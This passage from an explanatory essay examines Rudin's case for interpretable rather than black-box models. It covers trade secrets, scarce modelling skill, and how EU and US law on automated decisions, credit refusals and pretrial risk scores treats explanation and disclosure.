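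This reply works well when the only way to improve a score is to improve the thing it measures. The CORELS list is hard to cheat because nobody can change their age, and the surest way to avoid another recorded offence is not to commit one. The reply works badly for fraud detection. If a bank blocks any purchase over $500 from a new device, a thief who knows the rule will spend $490, so a rule that worked while it was secret may fail once it is public.

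The bank can prevent this by keeping a simple rule secret, and its own staff can still read and correct the rule. But Rudin's definition of a black box includes secret models, so her first proposal might forbid such a rule if an equally accurate public model existed. A regulator could deal with secrecy and complexity separately, for example by letting an independent inspector read the bank's rule.

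### Trade secrets

A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if its customers could make the same prediction using rules written on an index card. Rudin regards this as the main obstacle to interpretable models and thinks only policy can overcome it.

Rudin argues that secrecy also separates profit from responsibility. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score is unaffected. She compares this with the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Outsiders can't find out why BreezoMeter's model failed during the wildfires, but Rudin concedes that the company might never have developed the model if it had been forced to reveal it.

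Her solution is to pay the developer a lump sum and release the model to the public. She expects the work to appeal to academics and charities. If a hypothetical state paid $10 each for 50,000 risk assessments a year, it would spend $500,000 annually, so a single payment of $1 million for a public model would pay for itself in two years.

However, a lump sum pays for a model as it stands on the day of delivery. Policing and record-keeping change, so someone has to keep checking the model against new cases. A licence fee at least gives the seller a reason to stay involved, even if some sellers do little to earn it. A state that bought a model outright would also have to budget for those checks.

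### Scarce skill

Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more work. She adds that many organisations have nobody who knows how to build them, partly because universities now train researchers in deep learning instead. Buying interpretable methods from a company may not solve the problem, since she found some of these companies' accuracy claims unimpressive.

Her reply is that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. This is convincing for a national court system, where a few months of work could affect hundreds of thousands of people, but less so for a small clinic with one part-time analyst. The clinic could use a scoring system developed elsewhere, since one that fits on a card is easy to share, but it would still have to check that the points suit its own patients.

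The same shortage affects another common argument for black boxes, that they find hidden patterns in data. Rudin answers that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too. But she accepts that this depends on a researcher who can design a model flexible enough to fit the pattern and simple enough to show it. Requiring every organisation to use interpretable models before it has such researchers could produce many bad models. The second proposal carries less risk, because an organisation that built a poor interpretable model would have to report the model's results but not use it.

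### What European law requires

None of the laws and guidance in this table requires an interpretable model. They differ in what they give the person affected and in who can see the model.

| | Explanation for the person affected | Disclosure of the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes | No, but an authority or court may examine material that a company calls a trade secret |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for many high-risk uses | No, but organisations using a system must receive instructions |
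| US credit rules | Yes, the main reasons for a refusal | No |
| US bank guidance | No | No |
| Idaho's pretrial law | Yes, the calculation of the defendant's own score | Yes, to the public |

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, which reproduces the article, lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract or authorised by law. It also notes that the UK has replaced Article 22 with its own articles. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

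A company that sells only a score and leaves the decision to someone else may still be subject to both articles. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

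Rudin had complained that European law didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The court partly answered this in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too low. The court's main finding, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), was that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

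The company has to describe the "procedure and principles" behind the decision so that the person can tell which of their data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The court held that a complex formula wouldn't be a sufficient explanation. It suggested instead telling the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

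A lender that uses a black-box model can comply with a requirement to explain its decisions, but the explanation must give the reasons the model actually used. If the lender took a reason from a stand-in model and the real model hadn't used it, the applicant would be challenging the wrong thing. Complying would be much easier with a short rule list, because the lender could show the applicant the rule it applied.

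A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person affected by the decision. Trade secrets therefore don't automatically exempt a company from explaining a decision, though the person may never see everything the authority or court sees.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring and hiring. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. A supplier may be able to meet this requirement without an interpretable model, by providing good instructions and explanation tools. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role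 and the main elements of the decision. A bank could describe both without revealing how the model combined its variables. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### What US law requires

American lenders have to give the main reasons when they refuse credit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a main reason. The rule, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, states that it isn't enough to tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

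But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time. It can give "age of automobile" even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. She can check the facts behind these reasons, but she may not know what to change.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These can give different answers. In this invented example, an applicant scores 40 points and needs 60:

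| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Debt | 15 | 18 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 13 | 12 |

Compared with people who barely passed, a rejected loan applicant is 10 points behind on payment history, 8 on residence and 3 on debt. Compared with all applicants, she is 15 behind on debt, 12 on payment history and 7 on residence. If the lender gives her the two largest gaps as reasons, it leaves out debt under the first comparison and residence under the second. Even a fully transparent model doesn't settle which reasons to give, although an applicant who could see the whole scorecard wouldn't need the lender to choose for her.

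Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in a scoring system, but a neural network has no such points. The commentary allows any other method that produces substantially similar results, so a lender could try to calculate each factor's contribution after training. The reasons would then depend on a post-hoc explanation, which may not be faithful to the model.

In a 2022 circular, which the law firm Krieg DeVault quotes in part, the bureau said a lender couldn't excuse itself by claiming that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal didn't remove the duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from the rule and its commentary. The bureau amended the wider regulation in April 2026, but the three main changes listed in Bradley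 Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* don't concern the reasons for a refusal.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies treat complexity as a source of risk and ask banks to understand the models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret. When checking the theory behind a model is impractical, a bank can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. Such a comparison resembles Rudin's second proposal, except that the bank could use another black box and wouldn't have to publish the results.

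The guidance is also optional. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

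A 2019 Idaho law requires builders of pretrial risk assessment tools to open the records and data behind them to public inspection, and it lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. Builders can't cite trade secrets to withhold this material in a criminal case. Such disclosure would have ended the dispute over how COMPAS works. But the law doesn't limit complexity, so a builder could comply by publishing a large neural network. A defendant could then have an expert rerun the calculation and check that his age was entered correctly, but he might still not know why his score was high.
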